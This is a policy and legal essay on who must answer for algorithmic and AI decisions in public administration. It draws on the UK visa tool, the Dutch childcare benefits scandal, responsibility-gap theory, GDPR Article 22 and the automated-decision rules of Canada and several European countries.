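From 2015, the British Home Office used a tool that rated visa applications green, amber or red according to criteria that included nationality and age. Caseworkers then decided each application. They approved 96% of green applications, 81% of amber and 49% of red. Any useful risk rating would produce a gap, so these approval rates don't prove that the tool was unfair. They also don't show how much of the gap came from the applications and how much from the colour's effect on the caseworker.

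The office rules gave caseworkers good reason to follow the colour. Managers expected 75 decisions a day on green applications and 25 on red ones, which in an eight-hour day is just over six minutes for a green application and about 19 for a red one. Managers did not have to review decisions that matched the rating, so a caseworker might have to explain approving a red application but not refusing it. The government refused to disclose the factors and weights behind the colours.

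The other case concerned Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced to six years in prison and five of extended supervision. The trial judge referred to a COMPAS score that rated him at high risk of reoffending. Loomis appealed, and Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence partly because the score was only one factor among several. Loomis had a known forum and a judge who gave reasons, but neither he nor the judge could check how the score was calculated, because the method was a trade secret.

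Gualdi and Cordella conclude that AI becomes entangled with the legal and administrative rules around it. The software simplifies the rules to make them computable, and the office then adapts its routines to the software. In a later chapter, *Artificial intelligence to support public sector decision-making* (2024), they call the result "entangled accountability", in which the machine and the human share responsibility.

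The first half of this argument is more convincing than the second. An inquiry into only the visa tool's code would miss the daily targets, and one into only the caseworkers would miss the colour ratings, so a proper account has to cover the whole arrangement. But software cannot justify its actions to a parliament or suffer from a penalty. Busuioc places responsibility with the people who supply, buy and use these systems, which fits Bovens's definition better. People at the Home Office chose the tool, the targets and the review rule, and could have explained those choices.

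### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. *Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020), the report of a parliamentary committee, describes how the authority treated parents it suspected of fraud. If a parent had missed a signature or failed to pay part of her own contribution, the authority could reclaim the full year's allowance. It also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected their childcare provider. Parents it accused of malice or gross negligence had to repay everything in 24 monthly instalments, and those who could not risked losing their cars or homes.

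A predictive model played a limited part. As the authority stepped up its checks in 2013, this risk classification model selected applications for officials to examine by hand. It was trained on earlier correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), it scored the risk that an application was inaccurate, which is not the same as fraud. The Dutch data protection authority found that the model discriminated, at least between March 2016 and October 2018, because it used applicants' nationality.

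The penalties came from the tax authority's "all or nothing" rule, not from the model. The authority adopted the rule after asking the government's lawyer about it in 2009. He preferred a case-by-case approach but considered the strict one arguable, and the highest administrative court accepted it until October 2019. Many of the mass stops instead followed investigations of childcare providers by an anti-fraud team known as CAF.

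In 2014, according to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the odds of selection by the model were 8.4 times as high for people of foreign descent as for others. For CAF investigations, the odds were 16.1 times as high. (Odds are the chance of being selected divided by the chance of not being selected.) These ratios don't explain the disparities, but they show that removing the model would have left the larger one, in CAF investigations, in place.

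Ministers and senior officials explained themselves under oath in November 2020, years after the harm began. Two former state secretaries, the junior ministers in charge of the tax authority, said they had not known how it treated whole groups of parents. One of them, Eric Wiebes, had told parliament in 2017 that there was no evidence of unnecessary suffering. At the hearing he called that answer idiotic. The committee found that parliament had repeatedly received incomplete, inaccurate or late information. Senior tax officials had noted in 2015 that they should raise the risk to innocent parents with politicians. The item stayed on their list for a long time, then disappeared, and the documents do not show what became of it.

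Parents fared worse than parliament because the authority did not explain its decisions clearly and dealt with objections slowly, without a reviewer independent of the first one. The hearings did little to explain the model either, because the committee's remit excluded risk profiles based on nationality, which the data protection authority was investigating separately.

The cabinet resigned in January 2021 (Clifford Chance, *Dutch government fraud scandal leads to record breaking GDPR fine*, 2022). The data protection authority later fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the use of nationality data (GDPR Enforcement Tracker). It added a fine of €3.7 million for a separate, wider blacklist of suspected fraudsters (DutchNews.nl, *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist*, 2022). Both fines came out of public money. The first was about a ninth of the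 €25 million that the tax authority had received for extra checks and was supposed to recoup every year by reducing wrong payments.

By Bovens's definition, the cabinet was accountable, because ministers answered questions, a forum judged them and they lost office. He also considers collective accountability suitable for small bodies such as cabinets. But the cabinet's resignation did not make accountability clear. It had the same consequence for every minister, although the committee had found that they knew different things at different times. It did not apply to the officials who chose the "all or nothing" rule or the judges who upheld it. It gave parents neither an explanation of their own case nor their money back.

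A second parliamentary inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), blamed the cabinet, parliament, the agencies and the courts, and warned that the underlying patterns persisted. It recommended making the government legally accountable for discriminatory acts, which suggests that the resignation had not settled the matter. Redress was also slow. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reported that courts had removed 3,104 children from affected families. Of 722 families who had asked for help, 30 had obtained more visiting rights, and in 23 cases the children were back home.

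### An accountability table for the invented agency

The Dutch parents needed to know whom to ask long before there was an inquiry. The hypothetical agency could publish a table like the one below before it starts using its model. The standards are examples, and the agency would have to choose its own and defend them publicly.

| What needs explaining | Who answers | To whom | By what standard | What can follow |
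|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why the agency stopped this payment | The agency, through the manager of the official who decided | The claimant, then a tribunal | Evidence in the file shows an error, whatever the score | The tribunal restores the payment and awards compensation |
| Whom the model flags | The director of fraud and error | The national auditor, every year | At least 20% of flagged claims contain an error, and false alarms are about equally common across nationalities | The auditor publishes the failure, and the director must correct or suspend the model |
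| Why the agency checks 5,000 claims and accepts 4,000 false alarms | The chief executive | A parliamentary committee | The agency has published the expected savings and the expected harm to claimants | The committee demands a different limit, and the minister can replace the chief executive |
| Why the model changed | The supplier | The director of fraud and error | The director approved the update in writing after a test | The agency withholds payment or ends the contract |
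| Why an official followed or rejected a flag | The official | Her manager | She recorded a reason based on the file | Retraining or, for serious misconduct, discipline |
| Why warnings about harm went unanswered | The minister | Parliament | The agency investigated repeated complaints within three months and reported the result | Parliament orders an inquiry or withdraws its confidence |

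## The argument that public decisions need an answerable human

The accountability table names a role in every row, but it doesn't explain why a person has to fill the role. The argument for this has four premises:

1. When the state uses its power over people who cannot opt out, it must justify that use to them or to a forum acting for them.
2. Justification needs someone who can give reasons, face questions and bear consequences.
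3. An AI system cannot be that someone.
4. A person can fairly answer only for what she could understand and influence.

So an identifiable human must keep enough control of the decision to answer for it. This follows only if "someone" means a human being, not an agency or a company. The conclusion also leaves open how much control is enough.

### Why the state owes people reasons

The first premise applies to benefit claimants because they cannot switch to another provider. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) discusses automated decisions using the philosopher John Rawls's test of legitimate power. Rawls assumes that reasonable people will disagree about important moral and political questions, because the questions are complex and people's experiences differ. He concludes that power over them is legitimate only if it follows a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person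 would reject. Its defenders have to rely on public reasons, such as equal basic rights or the rule of law, which people can accept whatever their religion or philosophy.

Rawls's test concerns the constitution, so it doesn't by itself entitle a claimant to reasons for a single stopped payment. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) helps to support that entitlement by arguing that showing a decision was correct does not settle whether the proper body made it in the proper way. A claimant who did misstate her income can still ask who stopped the money and under what rule.

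Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, give two grounds for holding public bodies to account. The practical ground is that officials who expect questions are more likely to behave well. This depends on evidence, and they concede that public scrutiny may work only in the few cases that attract media attention. The democratic ground is that people who govern themselves have a right to control those who govern, whether or not using that right improves anything. They accept that this may not persuade everyone, especially if the public lacks the interest or skill to take part. The right is easier to defend for a claimant who has lost money, because that person has reason to want an explanation even without any interest in AI policy.

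Galetta and Hofmann (2023) explain in *Evolving AI-based Automation* that European Union law contains versions of the first two premises. Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any limit on those rights to have a basis in law that people can look up. Program code does not count as law, even where it functions as a regulation. In a case about online platforms that had to police copyright, the EU's Court of Justice held that the need for clear rules is "all the greater where the interference stems from an automated process".

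The Charter also obliges EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions, and the court's case law applies similar principles to member states. The reasons should let the person understand the decision and judge whether to challenge it, so they have to concern her own case. Since 2016 French law has given people a right to learn which criteria an algorithm used and how much weight each had. Galetta and Hofmann find the early experience unpromising, because knowing how a system works may not explain a particular decision. They think an agency should disclose that it used an automated tool, what information the tool considered, how it processed that information and how its output affected the decision.

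At the hypothetical benefits agency, a claimant who learns only that her claim scored 0.83 can do nothing with the number. If she learns that the March payroll record shows income missing from her form, she can send in a corrected payslip.

### Why software cannot do the answering

*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) argues that democratic legitimacy requires the public to be able to understand and evaluate the reasoning behind decisions, and that machine-learning systems struggle to meet this requirement because they are complex and opaque. Opacity is a weak foundation for the third premise, because some models are simple enough to read, and a current language model can write a fluent letter of reasons and reply to follow-up questions.

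The requirement to bear consequences supports the premise more firmly. A minister can lose office and a supplier can lose a contract, so both have reason to be careful beforehand. If the agency deletes a faulty model, the model loses nothing it cares about, as far as anyone can tell today. Loi and Spielkamp likewise treat humans as the only agents capable of accountability, but only while machines lack the features needed for human-level agency. The premise is therefore about existing systems and might not hold for every possible machine.

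Even if sanctions exist only to improve future conduct, and retraining a model is sanction enough, somebody has to decide that the model went wrong, order the retraining and check the result. A claimant or an auditor would want to question that person.

### The responsibility gap

The fourth premise limits whom a forum can fairly hold to account. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the principle that a person is responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives based on them. He imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss.

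Matthias then gives the vehicle a program that learns from its own journeys which terrain is easy to cross. The vehicle drives into a hole because of something it learned on Mars. The technician gave no command, and the programmer can truthfully say that the method was sound and that the information that caused the accident was not in the original program. Nobody had enough control over the machine's action to take responsibility for it, and Matthias calls such cases the responsibility gap.

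Matthias traces the responsibility gap to the way engineers build learning systems. A programmer can find and correct a faulty rule in a program made of written rules. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numerical weights, so there is no written rule to find. Some systems also keep learning by trial and error while in use, so their makers must allow errors. Matthias thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the gap.

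His argument applies less well to the invented agency's model, which learned from past claims before the agency began using it. If nobody retrains it, the agency can test it on old claims and expect it to treat similar new claims similarly. The argument would apply more fully if the model adjusted itself every night.

Even then, Matthias overstates the gap. A director who knows she cannot predict what the model will do with a particular claim can still answer for her choice to use it. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) makes this point about a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling self-adjusting lifts without a proper warning.

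Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that Matthias described only one gap, in culpability, which arises when nobody can fairly be blamed. They add three others:

- A gap in moral accountability arises when people can no longer explain their own conduct to each other, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient why she reached a diagnosis.
- A gap in public accountability arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, for example because a private supplier made the important choices.
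- A gap in active responsibility arises when the people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

Only the first is about blame. A forum can demand an explanation even if nobody was at fault, and an engineer may clearly have been careless even if no claimant or auditor has a right to question her.

Loi and Spielkamp show how such gaps can arise in ordinary office work, without advanced technology. They describe automation as a person delegating a task to a system. Ideally, the system does what she intends, and she understands how relying on it affects her thinking and stays fully responsible. In practice, responsibility may be spread over many people, someone else may have imposed the system's goals on her, or she may not understand what the system does.

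In their example, a public servant ranks job applicants with rating software. She is poorly trained and short of time, and her managers encourage her to use the software for everything. When a rejected applicant asks why, she truthfully says that the rating seemed the fairest and most accurate method available. But she doesn't know that the software is unsuitable for that post, so her answer is not good enough, and blaming her would not produce a better one. Her managers could give one, but the applicant may have no right to an explanation from them.

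### Institutions, compensation, opaque officials and older software

An agency can answer to a tribunal as an institution, even if no official has looked at the case, and EU law places the duty to give reasons on the administration. Loi and Spielkamp describe an indirect form of public accountability, which also does not require a human to have made the original decision. An auditor has a legal right to ask questions and receive truthful answers, the courts can impose sanctions, and the public controls both through the laws its representatives pass.

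But an institution can only answer through people with the relevant knowledge. If nobody at the agency understands the model, the agency can only tell the auditor, who has a right to truthful answers, that nobody knows. Bureaucracies can produce responsibility gaps without any AI, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out, so moving the duty from a person to an office doesn't remove the problem. The objection defeats the requirement that a human decide every case, but the institution still needs people who understand the system and can change it.

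A different objection to the argument is that if the agency compensates everyone it wrongly refuses, looking for a culprit may seem pointless. Under strict liability, whoever runs an activity must pay for the harm it causes, even without fault. Matthias notes that taxes and insurance already spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that knowing who pays does not settle who is responsible or how to prevent the next case. A rich organisation may find it easier to pay than to change, and liability does not cover risky conduct that has not yet caused provable harm. They similarly worry that making AI systems legal persons could draw attention away from the people behind them. Their argument is even stronger for public bodies, because they compensate people with public money. However, a claimant whose small payment arrives three days late may want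 only the money.

A further objection is that officials are opaque too, so it would be unfair to demand from software an inner transparency that no official can offer. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* considers the possibility that people's explanations are often rationalisations after the event. An official may sincerely write that she refused a claim because of a missing bank statement, when the claimant's manner had already put her off. Matthias similarly argues that people use examinations and psychological tests because they cannot look into each other's heads.

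The reply is that a tribunal can test the reason without access to the official's mind, by checking whether the bank statement was missing and whether the law makes that a ground for refusal. By giving the reason, the official also commits herself to it, and a lawyer can ask why she paid another claimant whose statement was missing. But if reasons matter because others can test them, a tribunal could test reasons written by software in the same way. The difference is that an official has to stand by her reason afterwards, and that again depends more on her facing consequences than on her giving an explanation.

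Governments have also long let computers apply rules without much protest. In Norway, according to research that Galetta and Hofmann cite, computers make most tax decisions about individuals, decide more than 70% of applications to the state educational loan fund and handle most housing benefit applications. Speed cameras issue fines in many countries. If these decisions are acceptable, there cannot be a general requirement to involve a human in each case.

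That is correct, and it fits the argument, because humans keep control through the rule: a person wrote the tax rule, others can read it, and an official can correct it if it is wrong. However, Galetta and Hofmann warn that programmers usually have to interpret the law when they turn it into software, so the idea of a decision with no discretion is mostly an illusion. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also find responsibility gaps in systems that do not learn. For instance, contractors running American welfare software could not or would not explain its mistakes. Readable rules therefore make it possible for someone to answer for a decision, but they do not ensure that the agency provides that person.

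### A system that errs less than any official

The most difficult objection is that a more accurate system may treat people better. Suppose the invented agency adopts a system that decides all 100,000 claims on its own. The system gets 1% of claims wrong, compared with 3% for the agency's best official. It refuses 4,000 claims, 400 of them wrongly, and pays 96,000, 600 of them wrongly. Each refusal letter consists of one sentence stating that the claim does not meet the conditions.

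Even if every official were as good as the best one, officials would get 3,000 claims wrong, compared with the system's 1,000. A claimant who did not yet know whether her own claim would be decided wrongly would have good reason to prefer the system. The agency can also defend its choice in public by citing these numbers.

The numbers justify the policy, but they don't explain why a particular claimant was refused. Although the system errs in only one decision in a hundred, a refused claimant has a one in ten chance of being among the 400 wrongly refused. She can't tell from the letter whether to send a payslip or a rent contract. The system's mistakes are harder to correct than officials' mistakes, even though it makes fewer of them. This version tests the second premise, that justification needs someone who can give reasons, and suggests that a good record is not a full substitute for that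 person. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly argues that accuracy is necessary but insufficient, and that agencies also owe people reasons, participation and review.

The agency could meet this demand and keep the system. It already has enough staff to check 5,000 files a year, so officials could re-examine all 4,000 refusals and write their own reasons. Officials would then decide the claims where people lose money, and the system would handle the other 96,000. This would help only if the officials really reconsidered the evidence, and reviewers often have reasons not to.

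Now suppose that the system gives reasons, so that each letter identifies the record that led to the refusal and the rule that applies. This tests the third premise, that an AI system cannot be the one who answers. Whether the premise holds depends largely on where the reasons come from. Galetta and Hofmann, like Busuioc, warn that a second program may construct reasons that differ from what actually decided the case. A claimant might then disprove the stated reason and still lose, because the refusal was based on something else.

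If the reasons are accurate, she can correct a wrong record without speaking to anyone, and the case for a human in every decision is much weaker. But the record may be right, and she may want to know why a single bonus in March should count as regular income. The system can explain the rule to her, but nobody can hold it accountable for defending the rule. If the rule is unjust, somebody has to change it and explain why it lasted so long.

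In the other variation the letters again contain no reasons, but the agency repays every wrongly refused claimant within a week, with interest, without her having to ask. This tests the second premise, that someone has to bear consequences. It also tests how much the fourth premise matters, because whether anybody could fairly take the blame is less important if nobody needs to take it. A week's delay may do no lasting harm to a claimant with savings, but one who misses her rent may be evicted, and paying her interest won't reverse the eviction.

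Automatic repayment also works only if the agency can tell which decisions were wrong. It might compare them with tax records a few days later, but then it would miss any error that also appears in the tax records. If the system wrongly refuses the same 400 people every year and repays them every time, somebody should be asking why, but repayment only reduces the harm and doesn't make anyone responsible for finding the cause.

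Finally, suppose the system gives accurate reasons and compensates people for its errors. A claimant then has little to complain about in her own case, but the question of who chose the system's goals remains. That question tests the first premise, that the state must justify its power to the people subject to it. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a company whose chief executive has sounder ethical and economic principles than the government. She builds them into the software in place of what the administration ordered, the administration doesn't notice, and the community is better off. Loi and Spielkamp call this a benign technocracy and deny that it is democratic self-government.

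Loi and Spielkamp's example depends on the secrecy. If parliament had debated and adopted the executive's principles, the same software would raise no such objection. So the example supports public control over the system's purpose, but gives no reason to have officials decide the claims. A person who values good results above self-government may also be content with the technocracy. They give her no practical reason to change her mind, because they have stipulated that the results are better.

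Accepting some errors without blame is also reasonable up to a point. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by Simpson and Müller (2016), who compare AI to bridges. A bridge may collapse even though everybody took reasonable precautions, and society accepts this if engineers have kept the risk as low as technically feasible, both overall and for each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable, but argue that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI, and that engineers should not settle it alone. The agency's 400 wrongful refusals might be an acceptable number, but a body that answers to the public should decide that.

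### How much control the argument supports

The four premises support requiring control by some human at some level, which is a weaker requirement than a human decision in every case. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a similar condition, called tracing. For each relevant action of a system, at least one person involved in designing, developing or using the system must know enough about what it can and cannot do. She must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for the action, and be able to live up to that responsibility. She need not have approved the action.

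The answerable person can work at different levels. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2025) argues that AI moves discretion within an institution rather than simply reducing or increasing it. One example is SALER, which looks for irregularities in public purchasing in the Spanish region of Valencia. Civil servants treat its alerts as starting points and can reject them, so they control individual cases, whereas people control the rules for an automated tax assessment.

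The EU's Court of Justice has also focused on the level of rules. In a Belgian case about airline passenger data, it considered a law that required criteria to be fixed in advance, and excluded self-learning systems that change those criteria without human intervention or review. Galetta and Hofmann read this as a ban on technology that people cannot review, not on machine learning in general. Italian administrative courts have gone further, holding in several rulings since 2018 that AI should not fully replace the decisions of human officials.

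The Italian position needs a premise that the argument does not contain, for example that everyone is entitled to have another person judge their particular circumstances. Many people believe something like this, including the British parents who feared that their child's nuances would be lost. It may well be true for care plans and prison sentences, but it is harder to believe for speeding fines.

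The weaker conclusion still rules out some common arrangements, such as a director signing for a model that nobody at the agency has tested, or an official opening every flagged file without the time or information to disagree with the score. It could allow a director who knows the error rates, has decided which claims the system may not handle and can switch it off, even if officials never see most of the claims.

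## What counts as a human decision

A director who can switch a system off and an official who opens every file both exercise human control, but they can change very different things. The usual terms do not distinguish between them. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) reports that researchers in several fields use "human-in-the-loop" for almost any human involvement with AI. In computer science, the term can even refer to a person who labels training examples for a model and never handles a live case.

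### Five kinds of control

An official makes a decision when she weighs the evidence herself and chooses the outcome. At the hypothetical benefits agency, she can ring the claimant, request another payslip or find a ground for payment that nobody had considered. She may read the model's score along with the other evidence.

An official approves a decision when the system has prepared one, such as a letter stopping a payment, that takes effect only when she signs. She can sign or refuse, and perhaps edit the letter, but the system has already determined what she is asked to decide and proposed an outcome.

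If she can only override the system, its decision takes effect unless she rejects it. Suppose she is ill for a week and nobody replaces her. If the letters need her approval, they pile up and claimants keep receiving their money, but if she can only override them, the payments stop while she is away.

Monitoring concerns the whole system. A director who follows the error rates might notice in March that the model has flagged too many self-employed people since January. She can change the model or switch it off, which protects future claimants but doesn't repay anyone who lost money in January.

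A reviewer on appeal re-examines one past case and can replace the decision, but usually only if the claimant asks. If an agency wrongly stopped 4,000 payments and one claimant in ten appealed, even a reviewer who made no mistakes would correct only 400 decisions, and the other 3,600 would stand.

| Kind of control | What the person can change | When | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the decision | The outcome and the reasons for it | Before there is a decision | No decision |
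| Approving | Whether a proposed decision takes effect | Before it takes effect | No decision |
| Overriding | One output of the system | Before or after it takes effect | The output stands |
| Monitoring | How the system treats later cases, or whether it runs | While the system is in use | The system carries on |
| Reviewing on appeal | The outcome of one past case | After the decision takes effect | The decision stands |

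*Constitutive vs. Corrective* classifies human involvement by its causal role, and its two categories fit the last column. Making and approving are constitutive because there is no decision without the person. The other three are corrective because the system's decision goes ahead unless someone steps in. But constitutive control is not always stronger. An official who signs 75 letters a day may influence fewer outcomes than the director who sets the score at which the model flags a claim.

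### When a prediction becomes the decision

A score of 0.83 becomes a decision only when somebody instructs the software to act on it, or when officials routinely follow it.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The right has applied since May 2018, but for years it was unclear whether a company that only calculates a score is making a decision.

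The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) answered that question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

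The court held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. They found the effect significant because a German court had established that banks refused consumers loans "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. They concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

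The judges wanted to close a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of the score, and the bank generally lacks the information to explain it.

The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. The prohibition applies unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A benefits agency would normally need a law. That law must contain safeguards, including at least the right to have a human intervene, to state one's views and to challenge the decision. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as a possible purpose of such a law.

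The ruling concerned a refused loan, so it doesn't settle whether a flag at the invented agency counts as a decision. One flag in five there leads to a stopped payment, far from "almost all", so the score doesn't determine who loses money, though it does determine whom the agency investigates. If an official only compares the file with payroll data, the claimant may never notice. But if the agency withholds her money during a six-week investigation, the flag affects her significantly, and she has a good argument that it was the decision.

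If the agency pays the 95,000 unflagged claims without anyone opening the file, it makes 95,000 solely automated decisions with legal effects. Article 22 makes no exception for decisions that people welcome. Read literally, it applies more clearly to these payments, the agency's least controversial decisions, than to its decisions on flagged claims.

The British visa tool shows how hard it can be to tell whether a rating decides a case. According to *When is a decision automated*, the Home Office maintained that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". By Gualdi and Cordella's figures, caseworkers refused about half of the red applications, so a red rating was much less decisive than a low SCHUFA score. The rating's influence depends on how often a caseworker would have decided differently if the same application had carried another colour. The Home Office could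 have measured this by giving several caseworkers the same application with different ratings. Outsiders have no way to find out, because the full details of the algorithm remain unknown even though the tool is no longer in use.

Under EU guidelines quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", so having an official click "confirm" is not enough. Oversight must be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture", and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The consultation paper concedes that nobody has yet fully defined meaningful intervention. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), advises organisations to examine both the system and the context in which people use it. That seems right, since an official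 with an hour per file has much more control than one with six minutes, even if both have the same screen and the same "reject" button.

### Laws that want a person in the case

The GDPR bans solely automated decisions, with exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 reversed this default in the UK's own version of the GDPR, and the new rules on automated decisions have applied since February 2026. As *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains, solely automated decisions are now lawful by default if they do not use especially sensitive data. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health records, so an agency could automate a housing benefit more easily than a disability benefit.

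Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. A minister can define by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. *Unequal Uncertainty* reports criticism that the Act is ambiguous and encourages token human involvement.

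The invented agency has an incentive to add a brief human check. If it admits that its decisions are automated, it must inform 5,000 people and be ready to reconsider each case. Paying an official to spend one minute confirming each flag takes about 83 hours a year and may free the agency from these duties. A regulator would then have to show that the check was not meaningful. The old ban created a similar temptation, but people now rely more on the safeguards for protection, so losing them matters more.

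Canada requires more human involvement when a decision can do more harm. Federal departments must complete a questionnaire that places each automated decision system at one of four levels, from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high impact). The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* allowed systems at Levels I and II to decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, where the effects of a decision are hard or impossible to reverse, a human had to make the final decision. The head of the department had to approve any Level III system before use, and the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, had to approve any Level IV system.

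The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft for the next revision, kept the requirement that people make the final decision at the top two impact levels. It would also have required them to review the system's recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness. At the lower levels, people would take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system. The government adopted a revised directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*, and human involvement still increases with the impact level.

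The scoring method therefore affects whether a human has to decide. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, as updated in May 2026, contains 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. A system with 90 points scores 53% and falls into Level III, which starts at 51%. Another 41 questions cover safeguards such as consultation, data quality and privacy. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for these, the tool deducts 15% from the system's risk score. The system then has 76.5 points, or 45%, and drops to Level II. Good documentation and careful data management can thus lower a system's level enough that no human has to make the final decision. This makes some sense if the safeguards reduce the risk, but a better privacy assessment doesn't help a claimant who wants a person to consider her circumstances.

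Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, even if an officer has the final say. This includes systems that produce scores, fraud estimates or summaries of client information that an officer uses to determine eligibility. A tool like the one that garbled a British social worker's assessment would be covered if officers used its summaries to decide who qualifies for help. The guide also covers pilots whose results affect real clients, whereas OMB exempts some small pilots in the United States. The guide excludes software that only applies a plain legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, because such software doesn't replace anyone's judgement.

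The directive is an internal government policy rather than a statute. It covers about 97 federal institutions but not the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes. A department can also apply for an exception to a requirement it cannot meet. Like OMB's waivers, these exceptions make a final human decision a somewhat weaker precondition than it first appears.

### Laws that want people to fix the rules in advance

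Other laws allow software to decide alone but restrict what it may decide and how it gets its rules. These laws rely on the GDPR's exception for decisions that national law authorises.

Under German administrative law, an authority may fully automate a decision only if it has a legal basis for doing so and the law leaves no discretion, either in interpreting the conditions or in choosing what follows from them (Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis 2021, *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government*). A computer may therefore decide claims for a fixed amount that goes to everyone with an income below a fixed line, but an official has to decide claims for help in cases of "particular hardship", because the law leaves open what hardship means for each claimant.

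In June 2018 the French Constitutional Council, which checks whether laws respect the constitution, reviewed a provision that let government agencies base decisions about individuals entirely on an algorithm. It upheld the provision because of its safeguards. The agency must disclose that it used an algorithm and explain its main features on request. It may not rely on the algorithm alone if explaining those features would reveal a protected secret, or when it reconsiders a decision at a person's request. Fully automated decisions may not use sensitive data.

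The Council then added a limit for learning systems. The agency must master the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in plain terms, how it was applied to her. The Council held that an agency therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation. This rule still applies in 2026. A model that retrains itself every night and uses the new version in the morning would fail the test, but one trained once on old claims might pass if the agency approved that version and can explain it.

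Finland goes further. Since May 2023, its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed authorities to automate a decision only if no aspect of the case needs individual consideration, or if an official has already assessed the aspects that do. The software must follow rules that people wrote in advance on the basis of the law. Authorities therefore cannot automate decisions with a model whose criteria were learned from past claims, even if the model is fixed after training. People who receive an automated decision must also be able to ask, free of charge, for a person to reconsider it.

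The Finnish law was partly meant to settle who is liable for automated decisions. Finland's constitution makes officials responsible for the lawfulness of what they do in office, and they can face criminal charges or damages. But when software decides a case, no official has handled it. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee had criticised earlier plans for automation partly because they left liability unclear. Under the 2023 rules, an authority must document the process and who is responsible for it, test it and formally decide to put it into use. Officials are then liable for these tasks. A claimant who receives a wrong decision can therefore trace it to people who wrote, tested or approved a rule, even though none of them handled her case.

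This solution satisfies much of the argument for an answerable human, because somebody knows the rule and can change it. It works less well when the fault comes from how several correct rules combine, since each official can defend her own part. It also relies on the authority to judge which cases need individual consideration, and an authority with a large backlog has a reason to find few such cases.

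### What each approach protects

A person deciding a case can notice something that no rule covers. A rule written in advance treats similar people alike and lets them work out what they will receive. Mitrou and colleagues describe this trade-off in software, where fixed rules give the same result for the same data but ignore the particulars of each case. They point out that where the law grants discretion, applying a uniform rule may be unlawful because the authority fails to use that discretion. They recommend more human control when relevant information is unstructured or missing from past data, when it is unclear which law applies, or when competing rights need balancing.

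Fixed rules are also easier to update when the law changes. Mitrou and colleagues mention a public body that tested an AI tool for processing housing benefit applications and gave it up. The tool had to estimate income in advance, and frequent changes in legislation made this impossible. A programmer can edit a written rule on the day a new law takes effect, while a model trained on decisions under the old law may need months of new cases to learn the change.

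But written rules can do serious harm. The Dutch "all or nothing" rule was readable and predictable, and humans had chosen it. Officials also handled many of the cases, so a person was usually involved. Requiring written rules or human involvement would not have protected parents from officials who applied a harsh rule faithfully; they needed somebody willing to question the rule.

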